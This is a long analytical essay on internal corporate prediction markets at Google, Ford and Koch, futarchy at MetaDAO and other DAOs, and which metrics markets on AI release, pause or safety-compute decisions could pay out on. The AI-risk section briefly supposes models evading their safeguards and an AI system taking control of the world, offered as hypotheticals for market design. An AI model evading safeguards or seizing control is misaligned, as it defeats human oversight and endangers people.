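Ford's market faced the hardest comparison, because it was tested against professional forecasters whose figures the company used to plan production, and very few traders could see those figures. But the test covered only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

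The experts' forecasts also contained information that the market price did not. The combination of forecasts that best fitted Ford's actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert a weight of 0.38, so Ford would have done better to use both than either alone.

At Google, the expert forecast was easier for the market to beat. The "expert" was typically a product manager whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the middle of those ranges as the forecast, but the manager may have put much less work into it than Ford's forecasters put into theirs.

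### Optimism about their own projects

Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates from 38 markets on project deadlines imply that a contract on timely completion priced at 50 cents paid only about 25 cents on average. Markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products had no statistically significant optimistic bias. Koch's markets, almost all on events outside the company, had very little bias of any kind.

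This pattern is discouraging for decision markets, because an organisation's decisions usually concern its own work. At Google, members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than others to bet on success. They may have been overconfident or wanted managers to think the project was going well. Programmers and employees at the main offices tended to bet the other way and earned higher returns.

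Traders' mood also affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded three to four percentage points higher, but the effect soon disappeared. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), an earlier paper on the same market by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike. The 1,465 traders therefore supplied fewer than 1,465 independent opinions.

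By the end of the period, the optimism had essentially disappeared. Experienced traders bet against it, and traders who had done well were more likely to keep trading. This is good evidence that an internal market can correct itself, but the correction took two and a half years, with new questions and results every quarter. An organisation that makes a few unusual decisions a year would give its traders much less practice.

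Hanson was unimpressed by the Google research. In a comment reproduced in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson tells the truth on Googles enterprise prediction markets*, he asked "what value exactly is Google getting out of these markets", apart from looking cool. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to answer part of that question by randomly choosing which company goals would have a market and checking whether those projects turned out differently, but they calculated that Google had too few suitable goals to detect any plausible effect. Their study therefore measures how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether they improved Google's decisions.

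### Google's two markets

A group of Google employees started the company's first market, Prophit, as a side project in 2005. It covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, and its prices appeared on the home page of the internal website.

At least one of those prices led to action. Google had been trying to hire a senior executive for six quarters, and traders thought the next attempt would probably fail. Another executive joked at a company meeting about being shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google's leaders then changed their plans for the new team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

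Commenters in mfro's Hacker News thread on the market's history pointed out that the traders who had bet against the hire lost because the executives listened to them. One added that informed traders would learn to avoid such questions. A contract conditional on Google keeping its old plan could have protected these traders, because the change of plan would have cancelled their bets. But they would have earned nothing for a useful warning. MetaDAO's sceptics face the same problem when they stop a bad proposal.

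Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second prediction market, describes the first, Prophit, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). US gambling law and the politics around it blocked a plan to launch Prophit to the public, and Google abandoned the project in 2011. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, adds that the founders had left and nobody really knew what to do with the project. Google's own later account dates the market to 2005 to 2007, so it may have been little used for some time before it ended.

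Schwarz and his colleagues launched the second market, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions by December 2021. That was about seven times as many people as had traded in the first market's two and a half years of data. Gleangen's users bet play money and competed for places on a leaderboard.

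Schwarz and Taylor describe the forecasts on the first 200 probability questions as fairly accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the graph of those forecasts shows an error that traders would have corrected if real money had been at stake.

Even so, the Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives paid the market much attention. Its most popular use was to estimate when staff would have to return to the office.

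Schwarz blames the choice of questions. The market's questions included when Google would build a language model into Gmail and how large the company's next model would be. Executives would rather have known when Microsoft would do the same with Outlook and how large OpenAI's next model would be. He also argues that forecasting what competitors will do avoids most of the office politics of forecasting a colleague's project. But employees usually know much less about a competitor than about their own company, so the questions they can answer best are also the most likely to embarrass a colleague.

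### Why companies gave them up

Yagudin and colleagues wrote their report for Upstart, a lending company that uses AI, and advised it not to adopt an internal market. They allow exceptions for limited uses and for questions about the wider economy, where Koch's markets did well. They are much more confident that internal markets fail to catch on than they are about why.

#### Law

Gambling law explains the small prizes better than it explains why companies stopped running prediction markets. Hewlett-Packard and Siemens ran markets with real money, while Google and Ford used raffles. For legal reasons, Ford could not offer prizes to participants outside the US. Koch offered no money, yet 57 of the 58 people it invited took part, making an average of 220 trades each. Gambling law kept Google from opening its market to the public, but employees could still trade for prizes.

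Securities law is a more serious obstacle for a listed company. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that the company most wanted probabilities on matters such as acquisitions, but anyone who saw those prices would become an insider. Google therefore excluded the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. It could have limited such markets to people who already had the inside information, but there might have been only a handful of them.

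#### Questions and staff time

Trading took little time. The average trader at Google made 48 trades in two and a half years, which would total eight hours even at ten minutes each. The people who run a market have more to do, because they must write questions, correct those that others propose and settle disputes. Any Google employee could propose questions for Gleangen, and a dedicated team of moderators had to rewrite many of them.

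Yagudin and colleagues say a useful question must concern something employees know about and managers are unsure about, and its outcome must be clear enough to settle. These requirements often conflict. A commenter in mfro's thread recalled a public forecasting question on whether a country would block YouTube. The country slowed the site until nobody could use it, but did not technically block it. A company that asks whether a product launch will "succeed" would have the same problem. If it asks about the launch date instead, it may learn little about success.

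#### Betting on one's own work

An employee who has bet that a project will be late has a reason to delay it. But Google's prizes came to only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, and few people would risk their job for that. Schwarz says that researchers who have studied corporate markets found no evidence of manipulation. The risk of manipulation is therefore a poor explanation for why these markets closed, but it is a good reason to keep the stakes low. Larger stakes would encourage employees to do more research but also give them more reason to interfere.

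#### Forecasts that nobody uses

A forecast is valuable only if it improves a decision. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that managers might not notice even a 20% improvement, and would drop the market after a trial. They also note that ordinary forecasting methods have improved greatly since Hewlett-Packard's experiments, so a new market would have stronger competition. They argue that if internal markets were very useful, employees who changed jobs would have spread the idea.

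The way the markets ended fits this explanation, since people tend to fight harder to keep a tool they depend on. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with Caltech academics finished, and Google's first market faded after its main supporters left.

#### Unwelcome information

Hanson thinks managers avoid these markets because they expose hypocrisy and take away excuses. A project leader who misses a deadline can normally say that nobody saw it coming, but not if a contract on meeting the deadline had traded at 10 cents for months. Yagudin and colleagues also count social disruption among the likely causes of failure, and differ from Hanson mainly in how much weight they give it.

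Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. These cases are the best direct evidence for Hanson's view that managers dislike what the markets reveal, because a market that was merely not very useful would probably fade away whatever it forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz do not name the companies, so nobody else can check the details.

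Managers may have had better motives than protecting themselves. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that the managers may already have known about the problems and wanted to keep up morale. They may also have feared that a market forecast of failure would count as inside information, which would require the company to restrict trading in its shares or tell investors early.

Wernick's later experience gives Hanson's view some further support. As a venture capitalist, he offered to take about 25% less from founders who adopted his preferred methods of governance, and he tied a third to a half of that discount to prediction markets. Founders sometimes accepted the other conditions but always refused the markets, giving up that part of the discount, worth roughly 8% to 12%. They told him that their own judgement was better and that markets would lead to bad decisions. They may have been overconfident,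 but they knew their companies and may have been right.

The markets' low value is probably enough to explain why most companies lost interest. But the four closures matter more for futarchy, because managers who would close an advisory market over one bad forecast have even more reason to resist a market that can overrule them. Hanson now sees more hope in decisions that managers don't already control, such as how much money a company may raise from investors, or choices it makes jointly with suppliers and customers.

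### Internal markets in 2026

Google still appears to have an internal market. Schwarz created one there in 2020, and his 2026 Asterisk study of Polymarket and Kalshi refers to it as the company's current market. There is little public evidence about other companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's data ends in January 2013, and no study as large as theirs seems to have followed.

Demand for forecasts has also been lacking outside companies. In the same essay, Schwarz writes that Metaculus, a public forecasting site where he used to work, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Metaculus has also tried conditional questions about policies, but the people who might use the answers have not done so.

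Schwarz now expects AI to replace much of what these markets offer. In Collier's *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the essay, he says that the value of prediction markets is falling rapidly because people can ask a chatbot directly. His company sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in saying this. But a chatbot does avoid several problems companies had with the markets. It takes up little staff time, it can discuss a question too vague for a market to settle, and it can suggest what to do about the answer.

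A chatbot can't easily replace employees' private knowledge. If a team has quietly stopped believing in its deadline, the chatbot's forecast won't reflect that unless someone gives it the information. A manager can also ask for a forecast in private and tell nobody about an unwelcome answer. Managers would therefore find AI forecasts easier to accept than a market on the company's home page, but the forecasts would be less useful for holding them to account.

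Employees who want to profit from what they know can now do so on public prediction markets. PhoneArena's *How a Google engineer turned internal Google data into a $1.2 million profit and an arrest* reports that US authorities charged a Google employee for allegedly using confidential company data to bet on Polymarket about the most searched person of 2025.

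## Who keeps control, and why organisations stop

Managers could ignore or close the markets inside companies because those markets had no power of their own. MetaDAO's programs carry out a market's result without a manager's approval. But people still control the programs and do the work that follows a decision, and in many organisations they also choose what the market may decide.

### The keys to MetaDAO

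MetaDAO's filing on Blockworks' transparency pages describes two companies. MetaDAO LLC, a Marshall Islands company, owns the software and other intellectual property. It has no named officers and makes its decisions through the markets. Organization Technology, a Wyoming company, builds and runs the platform. It is MetaDAO's only service provider and receives up to $240,000 a month under an agreement that traders approved. Each year's budget needs new approval.

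Formally, this gives traders control through the markets. They can refuse the budget, and Organization Technology can't commit MetaDAO LLC to a contract without their approval. They also approved Hanson's fee for advice, which was 0.1% of the token supply over two years.

But Organization Technology also directs the wallet that can cancel proposals and upgrade the programs, and its members are among the people who hold the keys. Any three keyholders can act together, though the filing gives the total as five in one place and six in another. The power to upgrade is greater than the power to cancel, because whoever can replace the programs can change the passing threshold, the averaging rules or the way the vault pays out.

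A proposal can transfer the wallet to other people, according to the filing, but the current key holders could cancel that proposal first. The company can therefore block traders from replacing it, although they can cut off its pay.

MetaDAO's founders would have little to gain from such a fight. Under their 2024 pay plan, they receive 2% of the token supply for each $1 billion of market value, up to 10%. The market value was $108 million in July 2026, and a scandal over cancelled proposals would reduce it further.

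MetaDAO also has a good reason to keep the keys for now. Without them, it would have had to move every organisation to new programs to fix the vault fault that auditors found in 2024. The design has changed almost every year, so it is probably too early to give up the keys.

### Who writes the question

In other deployments, people keep control mainly by choosing what the market may consider. Optimism's organisers drew up the list of 22 projects and chose TVL as the measure. Velora put a committee in charge of creating markets. *Shutter Foresight Grants*, a proposal for a similar contest at another DAO, would have members vote on which projects qualify before traders forecast anything. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends such screening as the remedy against attacks.

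Kleros shows how much the choice of question can matter. Kleros Cooperative's *KIP-81* (2025) proposed that the DAO create 100 million PNK, its token, and sell them to the cooperative, which develops Kleros, for ETH at the market price. The sale needed a majority of members' votes, a favourable market test and the approval of the cooperative's assembly.

Critics in Kleros' forum thread *KIP-81* (2025) objected that the cooperative would get about a tenth of the supply at a fixed price, with nobody else able to bid. They suggested an open auction, payment in stages, or a price of 1,000 ETH rather than the 599 ETH that the tokens were worth. But the market on Futarchy.fi let traders compare the proposed sale only with no sale, not with these alternatives.

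The proposal also banned the DAO from spending its new ETH on buying back PNK. MetaDAO's traders almost always approve buybacks, so the ban would have ruled out a kind of proposal that a token-price market tends to favour.

The market's veto also has limits. Under Kleros' rule, the test lapses whenever Futarchy.fi is unavailable, so if that one company closed, these decisions would return to an ordinary vote. The rule exempts token programmes that predate it. One of them, which rewards the people who decide Kleros' cases, paid out 6.6 million PNK in September 2025, according to Kleros' *KIP-66*. At that rate, it would take about 15 months to distribute as many tokens as the disputed sale, without a market test.

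While the market was open, members also argued about the rule that averaged prices over only the final 24 hours. Early in the vote, the pass price was 2% below the fail price, yet a separate market gave the proposal more than a 70% chance of approval. Kleros' *KIP-84*, the proposal to change the rule, suggested that people might be expecting manipulation in those final hours and called for a seven-day average. Trading had reached about $46,000, and one member replied that no averaging period would help while so little money changed hands.

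The market's result probably didn't affect the decision. The cooperative's assembly approved the purchase, with its working members split eight to seven and four abstaining, but the DAO's members voted against it by 50.3% to 49.7%. The voting site still labels the proposal a success, and it is unclear where the market prices finished. If the vote stood, the case did not test whether members would accept a market result that went against them.

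### How a legal wrapper binds a team

A program can send tokens, but it can't hand over a trademark, a bank balance or a web domain. For those, an organisation needs a legal wrapper, meaning a company whose rules treat the market's result as the company's own decision. Projects that launch through MetaDAO typically form such companies in the Marshall Islands, according to Pine Analytics.

The company owns the project's assets, and the team works for it under contract. If traders approve a payment, the programs make it. If traders decide the project should close and sell its software, the team is legally required to cooperate, and the company could sue if the team refused.

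MetaDAO LLC might need to sue Organization Technology, but it is unclear who would bring the case. MetaDAO LLC has no named officers, and the people who normally act for it belong to Organization Technology. A token holder might be able to sue on its behalf, or its operating agreement might name someone who could. A judge would also have to decide whether a manipulated price still counted as MetaDAO LLC's decision.

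MetaDAO's filing cites no court ruling that has enforced a market result, and mentions courts only as a way to dissolve the company. The Ranger liquidation doesn't show whether a court would enforce one, because the money that holders recovered was already under the programs' control. A case where a team refused to give up something held off the blockchain would be a much better test.

### Which adopters still use the markets

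Most of the table's figures for the Solana projects come from an early 2025 review by Galaxy, which has a contract to make markets in MetaDAO's token. "Binding by design" means MetaDAO's programs carry out whatever result they receive, although the organisation may choose which decisions to send to them. "Unclear" in the last column means silence is the only evidence.

| Organisation | Force | Decisions | Ordinary voting beside it | Status in late 2026 |
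|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jito | Binding by design | At least one by March 2025 | Yes | Unclear |
| Marinade | Binding by design | At least one by March 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drift | Binding by design | Number unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Sanctum | Binding | Four by March 2025, and at least one since | Apparently not | In use in September 2026 |
| Ore | Binding | Number unclear | Apparently not | Unclear |
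| Gnosis | Advisory | None by rule | Yes | Nine-month pilot due to end in November 2026; renewal unclear |
| Kleros | Binding veto | At least one test, in November 2025 | Yes, a vote is also required | Unclear, though the rule has no end date |
| Velora | Advisory | None by rule | Yes | Stopped in April 2026 |
| Optimism | Binding for five grants | One contest | Yes, and a council made its own awards | Contest over; any repeat unclear |
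| Uniswap | Binding for one grant | One | Yes | Second round probably never ran; otherwise unclear |

Sanctum is the only one of the ten organisations that clearly kept using binding markets into late 2026. The lack of reports about Jito, Marinade, Drift and Ore could mean that they lost interest, or that they use a market only once or twice a year, when a decision suits it.

MetaDAO's founder predicted that the platform could become the default for Solana projects within six to 18 months, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, written as Sanctum's first market opened. At the time, Realms, a service for ordinary token votes, was more popular. By Galaxy's count, only nine DAOs had used MetaDAO by March 2025.

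The founder also admitted underestimating how hard it would be for people to learn how futarchy works. An organisation that already votes has to teach its members a new system, fund the markets and accept that the markets may overrule its members. It can avoid much of that trouble by keeping ordinary votes for most matters, as Jito and Drift did, but then people probably won't use the markets enough to become good at trading in them.

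### Why Velora stopped

Velora gave the clearest explanation for stopping. Its members had approved the advisory pilot with only 51.36% of the vote, according to DefiLlama's *Velora DAO*. Six months later, 0xlaita.eth wrote in *PIP-77* that usage had "remained limited" and that the markets no longer suited the DAO's narrower role.

The organisers may have had little chance to build up that usage. Velora's plan gave its Growth Committee the job of creating markets. But the *GTF third quarterly report* by SEEDGov, a firm that helps run Velora's governance, shows that preparations for the first market were still under way in the last quarter of 2025, after the six-month trial had begun. SEEDGov also recommended closing the committee, which had finished its term.

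Members were losing interest in voting too. Velora's first ten votes drew 708 addresses on average, but votes late in 2025 drew 42. SEEDGov attributes the drop partly to holders handing their votes to professional delegates, and the number of tokens behind each vote had risen. Still, there were few active members to recruit for a market that needed more than a handful of traders.

The pilot ended as part of a much wider cutback in the DAO's role. *PIP-77* closed the DAO's treasury, stopped its share of the service's fees and limited future votes to matters affecting the token. The treasury's assets, worth about $415,000, would go towards services from Laita Labs, the company that develops Velora. The proposer's online name suggests a link to that company. Members approved the plan with 65.8% of the vote.

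Velora therefore left token holders with much less to decide, rather than replacing its markets with a better way for them to decide. An advisory market could not have stopped the transfer, but a binding one would at least have forced the plan's supporters to hold up the token's price if traders thought the transfer would harm it.

The money in the markets had shrunk as well. By late March, about $19,000 remained in a pool that the DAO had funded with $50,000, half in its own VLR token and half in a dollar-linked currency. *PIP-77* doesn't explain the fall. If the pool spread its money over all prices, its value would follow the square root of VLR's price, so VLR would have lost about 86% of its value:

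$50,000 × √0.144 ≈ $19,000.

Holding the same tokens would have left about $28,600. On that assumption, most of the loss came from owning VLR, and about $9,600 came from supplying the market. The pilot's organisers had estimated a cost of at most $1,500, but that estimate was for a 50% rise in the token's price.

Company markets in earlier decades also tended to fade because nobody depended on them. Velora's was even easier to give up because its rules set a date when it would end without any action by members.

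### Whether MetaDAO pays its way

MetaDAO's revenue depends on how many tokens it launches and how much people trade them. In the last quarter of 2025, six projects raised $18.7 million through the platform, and MetaDAO collected about $2.5 million in fees. Pine Analytics put MetaDAO's spending at about $783,000, which made the quarter its first with an operating profit. Pine Analytics also warned that demand for token sales follows sentiment in the wider market, and noted that each launch had generated somewhat less excitement than the one before.

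The warning proved correct the next quarter. Blockworks Research reports that revenue fell from $2.52 million to $556,000. The accounts in MetaDAO's filing, which appear to cover the same quarter, put revenue at $886,451, perhaps because they count different income. They also show costs of about $1.43 million, almost twice Pine's figure for the previous quarter. The operating loss was therefore $547,388 using the filing's revenue figure, or about $878,000 using Blockworks'. The filing reports a net loss of $2.3 million, mostly because of a $1.7 million loss outside normal operations.

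By late July, MetaDAO's public dashboard showed a treasury of about $1.25 million. At the first quarter's rate of loss, that would last between four and seven months. Yet Pine had put MetaDAO's net assets at $16.5 million in December, which it estimated would cover 15 quarters of spending. Operating losses can't explain the drop, so the two figures probably cover different assets, or MetaDAO spent heavily on something else.

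Most of the $1.25 million was also in the trading pool that supports MetaDAO's own decisions. Spending that money on salaries would make it cheaper to manipulate the market used to approve them. MetaDAO could also raise money by selling new tokens, if traders approved their creation. At July's price, selling tokens equal to 5% of the supply would raise about $5 million before any discount. That would fund MetaDAO for longer, but existing holders would bear the cost if revenue did not recover.

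Decision markets earn MetaDAO very little. If the 0.5% fee applied to all $3.6 million of trading on proposals in the last quarter of 2025, they brought in $18,000, less than 1% of the quarter's revenue.

### Umia copies the model

MetaDAO also has imitators, such as Umia, a platform for launching projects on Ethereum and Base, a related blockchain. Like MetaDAO, Umia promises investors that the team can't take more than a fixed monthly allowance from the treasury, and that a legal wrapper binds the team to the markets' results. It uses a framework from MetaLeX, a legal-technology firm to which MetaDAO pays 7% of related revenue. Blockworks Research calls Umia "the MetaDAO playbook" moved to other blockchains.

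MetaDAO gave almost all its first circulating tokens to the public, but about half of Umia's 50 million tokens are for insiders and service providers, including 20.3% for backers of Chainbound, the company developing Umia. A public auction was to sell 35% of the tokens. If insiders keep their tokens whatever happens, fewer holders will be ready to sell against a bad proposal.

Umia's founder said in April that the technical and legal work was finished and aimed to launch in the middle of the second quarter. By late July, Umia had not announced a confirmed fundraising. Umia had shown that the legal and technical design is easy to copy, but not yet that investors want a second version. If they do, competition could push down the fees that pay for MetaDAO's development.

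### Refunds or better decisions

MetaDAO's launches may attract buyers mainly because the markets offer something close to a refund. When a token trades below its share of the treasury, a liquidation would pay holders more than selling, and traders usually approve it. Most other token sales don't give buyers this option.

This protection is valuable even if the markets are poor at judging contractors, budgets or strategy, because traders only have to compare the token's price with the cash backing it.

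The large sums that people offer in these sales are weaker evidence of demand than they look. Each buyer receives tokens in proportion to their deposit, and the project returns the unused money, so someone who wants $1,000 of tokens and expects to receive a tenth of their order has reason to deposit $10,000. Many buyers may also just hope for a quick profit, especially after Umbra's token rose to nearly five times its sale price.

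Continued use by these projects is also weak evidence of how well the markets decide. A new project accepts decision markets to raise money, and they become part of its treasury and legal structure. Leaving would require another market decision. An organisation that already has money and a working voting system can stop whenever it likes, so its continued use is better evidence. Sanctum is therefore stronger evidence than several new launches, but it is only one organisation.

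The two kinds of demand overlap, because when to close a failing project is an important decision that voters often put off. A fair test would let each holder exchange tokens for a share of the treasury at any time, without anyone trading on a proposal. Withdrawals could drain a project that most holders wanted to continue, which is an argument for a collective decision. But if investors were just as willing to buy tokens with this simpler right, they were probably paying for the refund rather than the market's judgement.

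## What a market on an AI development decision could pay out on

Before an AI developer can use conditional markets to make a decision, it has to choose what the contracts will pay out on. Suppose it faces three decisions: whether to release a finished model now or hold it back for six months, whether to continue a training run or pause it for three months, and whether to give safety research 10% or 20% of its computing power.

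A market on a DAO's decision can pay out on the DAO's token price, and a market on a grant programme can pay out on total value locked (TVL). For AI development decisions, the main candidates are the developer's share price, the number of AI incidents in the following year, the losses paid by insurers or awarded by courts, a panel's later verdict, and a national welfare index like Hanson's GDP+. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) gives four tests for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the data must continue to be published in the same form, nobody should be able to move the figure cheaply, and enough people must want to trade.

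| Metric | Releasing a model | Pausing a training run | Computing for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Counts profit and reputation, but little harm to others | Counts ground lost to rivals, but not public safety | Counts the cost, but not the benefit to other developers |
| Incidents within a year | Works for common harms, but rises with use | Too early if the model is not yet in use | Mostly too early |
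| Insured or court-awarded losses | Gives more weight to serious harm, but arrives late | Hard to link to the pause | Hard to link to the research |
| Panel's verdict | Can weigh all harms and benefits | Depends on a guess about what would have happened | Can judge the research directly |
| National welfare index | Covers the whole economy, but one model has little effect | Effect probably too small to see | Effect almost certainly too small to see |

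### Share price and harm to other people

Share price does well on all four tests. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, have long traded publicly. Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

The share price reflects some kinds of harm. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing for the share sale to risk factors. Anthropic warned that safety incidents could lead to regulation, damage its reputation and hurt its business. But shareholders lose nothing from harm that never affects the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks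 to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus.

Liability law can turn harm to others into a cost for shareholders, up to a point. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would gain $5 billion by releasing a model, but the release might cause an accident. The expected harm to other people is $6 billion in every row of this table.

| Possible accident | What the developer must pay | Expected change in its value |
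|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of $300 billion in harm | Nothing | +$5 billion |
| 2% chance of $300 billion in harm | Half | +$2 billion |
| 2% chance of $300 billion in harm | All of it | −$1 billion |
| 0.2% chance of $3 trillion in harm | All of it, until its money runs out | +$3 billion |

With full liability, the share price correctly counts against release in the third row. In the last row it favours release again, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The company would go bankrupt and its victims would bear the other $2 trillion. A law could require insurance, but probably no insurer could pay $3 trillion either. A tax equal to the expected harm would work at any scale, but the government would first have to estimate the harm, which is what the market was meant to do.

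Share price also leaves out benefits to others, such as what users gain beyond the price they pay, so it can count against a good release too. Safety research is a clear example, because if rivals can copy the results, the developer bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

Anthropic would also have trouble adopting a rule that always followed its share price, because it is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that such a company must balance shareholders' interests against its mission, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

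The price gap may be too small to use in any case. A $5 billion gain is 0.5% of the example company's value, far below MetaDAO's 3% threshold. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips several of these developers use, mostly moved no differently around those dates than at other times.

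### Incidents, losses, verdicts and welfare

A count of incidents can include harm to anyone, but someone has to define an incident. An example in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) shows how much a definition must cover. The condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people, anywhere in the world, by June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must also have been a substantial contributing factor.

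That last requirement is the hardest to settle. Fradkin and colleagues reject contracts on what AI "caused" because nobody can observe it. But without the requirement, the contract would also count incidents unrelated to the model.

A simple count of incidents also favours whichever option leads to less use. A model with 100 million users will probably produce more incidents than one that stays in the laboratory, even if it is safer than the models it would replace. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them will also seem more dangerous than one that doesn't.

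Someone who maintains the record used to settle a market may be able to profit by altering it. One Polymarket contract, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. According to Astral Codex Ten, the maps showed a false Russian advance a few hours before the market settled, and the contract paid out. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. If large bets depended on an AI incident database, it would need better protection than those maps had.

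Measuring harm by the losses that insurers or courts make someone pay gives more weight to serious incidents, and a court also examines who was responsible. But lawsuits can take years, companies often settle in private, and victims can't claim for every kind of harm. The total also depends on the law as much as on the model. In the first row of the liability table, for example, court-awarded losses would be zero however much harm the model did.

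A panel could consider harm that never reached a court, as well as the benefits of a release. It could also read the results of safety research and judge whether they justified the extra computing. For a pause, it would have to guess what the training run would have produced. Traders would forecast the panel's opinion, so the market would reproduce the panel's mistakes. The developer would also have a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

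A national welfare index is almost impossible for a trader to manipulate, but one decision barely changes it. If a model release raised the index by 0.1% and other events typically moved it by 2% a year, even a trader who predicted the release's effect exactly would be betting on a change one twentieth the size of the noise. The index would also not measure harm in other countries.

### When nobody can collect

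These metrics share a deeper problem if a decision could lead to a disaster that kills everyone or makes money useless. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Suppose a welfare index will stand at 100 if the developer holds a model back. If the developer releases it, the index will reach 110, but there is a 15% chance of a disaster after which nobody can collect on a bet. Counting the disaster as zero, the expected index after release is

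0.85 × 110 = 93.5,

so the developer should hold the model back.

The conditional prices will be 110 and 100, which favour release. To see why, let Y be what a contract pays and let M be the value of a dollar when the contract settles. M is 1 if life goes on and 0 after the disaster. If traders pay with dollars that stay in a vault until settlement, the correct price is

E[M × Y] ÷ E[M] = (0.85 × 110) ÷ 0.85 = 110.

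The contract becomes worthless in the disaster, but so do the dollars that paid for it, so a trader who knows the true risk has no reason to offer less than 110. The price would be the same whether the chance of disaster were 1% or 99%, although release is the wrong choice whenever that chance is above about 9%. Randomising some decisions can remove selection bias, but it would not help here because money would still be worthless after the disaster.

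*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same result for ordinary bets. A trader should pay at most the probability of an event given that humanity survives until settlement for a contract on that event. Contracts on events that make survival more likely will therefore trade too high. If the chance of extinction is 10% overall but 5% with a pause in AI development, a contract on the pause is worth about 1.06 times the probability of a pause (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

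The price doesn't reflect the risk of a disaster after settlement, for a simpler reason. If the contract pays out after one year and the disaster happens in the third, the buyer has already collected the money.

#### Early warnings

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets on dangerous events that people survive, such as accidents at biological laboratories. For AI, a contract could depend on how often models evade their safeguards or help with failed attacks. Traders would survive to collect their winnings, and such events happen often enough to show who forecasts well.

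This fix assumes that warning signs appear before the disaster and still predict it once decisions depend on them. A developer might eliminate each warning sign without removing its cause.

There is also some evidence that near-term indicators don't settle the main disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views together. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best indicators they found was expected to close the gap by only about 1.2 points. Even a perfectly accurate market on that indicator could be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

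#### Payment before the outcome

People who expect a disaster that kills everyone couldn't collect on a bet after it, so a sceptic could instead lend them money to spend beforehand, to be repaid in a year if the disaster hasn't happened. If the chance of disaster within the year is 15%, a promise of $100 in a year is worth $85 today, ignoring ordinary interest.

Traders could exchange such promises in two conditional markets. A promised $100 would trade at $85 if the developer releases the model and at $100 if it doesn't. Multiplying the index price of 110 by 0.85 gives 93.5, the correct figure. So in theory markets can reveal the risk, but only by comparing money now with money later.

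The borrower must want to spend more before a possible disaster, and the lender must trust the borrower to repay if the disaster never happens. Requiring the borrower to lock up an equal sum as collateral would leave the borrower with no extra money to spend. Many people would also gain little from a year of higher spending, however worried they were, so the discount could be far too small.

Hanson's *Refuge Markets* suggests trading tickets to a refuge stocked with food and power, because the tickets would stay valuable until shortly before the end. If tickets conditional on one policy cost more than tickets conditional on another, traders presumably think the first policy is more dangerous. This only works for disasters that the refuge would protect against. A mine full of supplies might help in a pandemic, but perhaps not against an AI system that had taken control of the world outside.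 In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson adds that prices would also depend on whether ticket holders could arrive in time and whether the staff would let them in.

#### Interest rates

The bond market already compares money now with money later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to cause human extinction, because people would see less point in saving. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, since people would have less need to save. The simplest version of their model is

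r = ρ + g ÷ σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (which includes the chance of dying), g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years.

This makes interest rates hard to use for decisions. In the loan example, paying $85 now for $100 in a year implies an interest rate of almost 18%. But with σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the rate would be the same if people were certain to survive and expected consumption to grow by 17% a year. A rule that rejected any decision that raised interest rates would reject the best outcomes as well as the worst.

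The link between rates and expectations may also be weaker than the model implies. Chow and colleagues found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect more growth, but their data came from ordinary times. They note that the effect of growth disappears if people care only about how their spending compares with other people's, or if new products keep extra money as desirable as before. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Maresca (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

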